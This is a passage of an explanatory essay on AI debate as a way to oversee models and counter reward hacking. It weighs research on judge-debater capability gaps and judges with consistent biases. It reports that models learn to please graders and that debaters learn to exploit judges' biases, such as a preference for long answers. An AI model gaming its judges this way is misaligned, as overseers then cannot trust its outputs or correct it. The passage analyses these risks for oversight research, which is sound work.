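Kenton and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that debate will keep working as models improve. They think it has a better chance of doing so than other remedies for reward hacking, because the critic improves along with the system it criticizes. Developers might also keep the gap in ability between judge and model small by having each generation of models judge the next. Irving and colleagues argued in 2018 that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities would limit what a debate could settle, but they did not know whether people are above that level.

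Other results give less reason for confidence. Engels and colleagues estimate that the success rate still falls as the gap grows, even with checking in stages. Højmark and colleagues expect models to focus more on pleasing graders as companies do more reinforcement learning. Even Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless restricted, and the word limit they impose also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

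Much of the disagreement is about what kind of mistakes judges make. If the mistakes are random, taking several verdicts will cancel most of them out. If a judge is always impressed by the same thing, such as a long answer, more verdicts from that judge won't help, and training will teach debaters to exploit the bias. The experiments so far have found plenty of these consistent biases. Restricting debaters has worked for the weaknesses researchers noticed, but they found those by comparing verdicts with known answers, which legislators often won't have.

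The strongest results for debate as a training method also come from mathematics. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive but wrong arguments may be much harder to detect on questions that involve value judgments or have no agreed answer. Most of the questions legislators asked about Safeguard and the German breeder reactor were of that kind.
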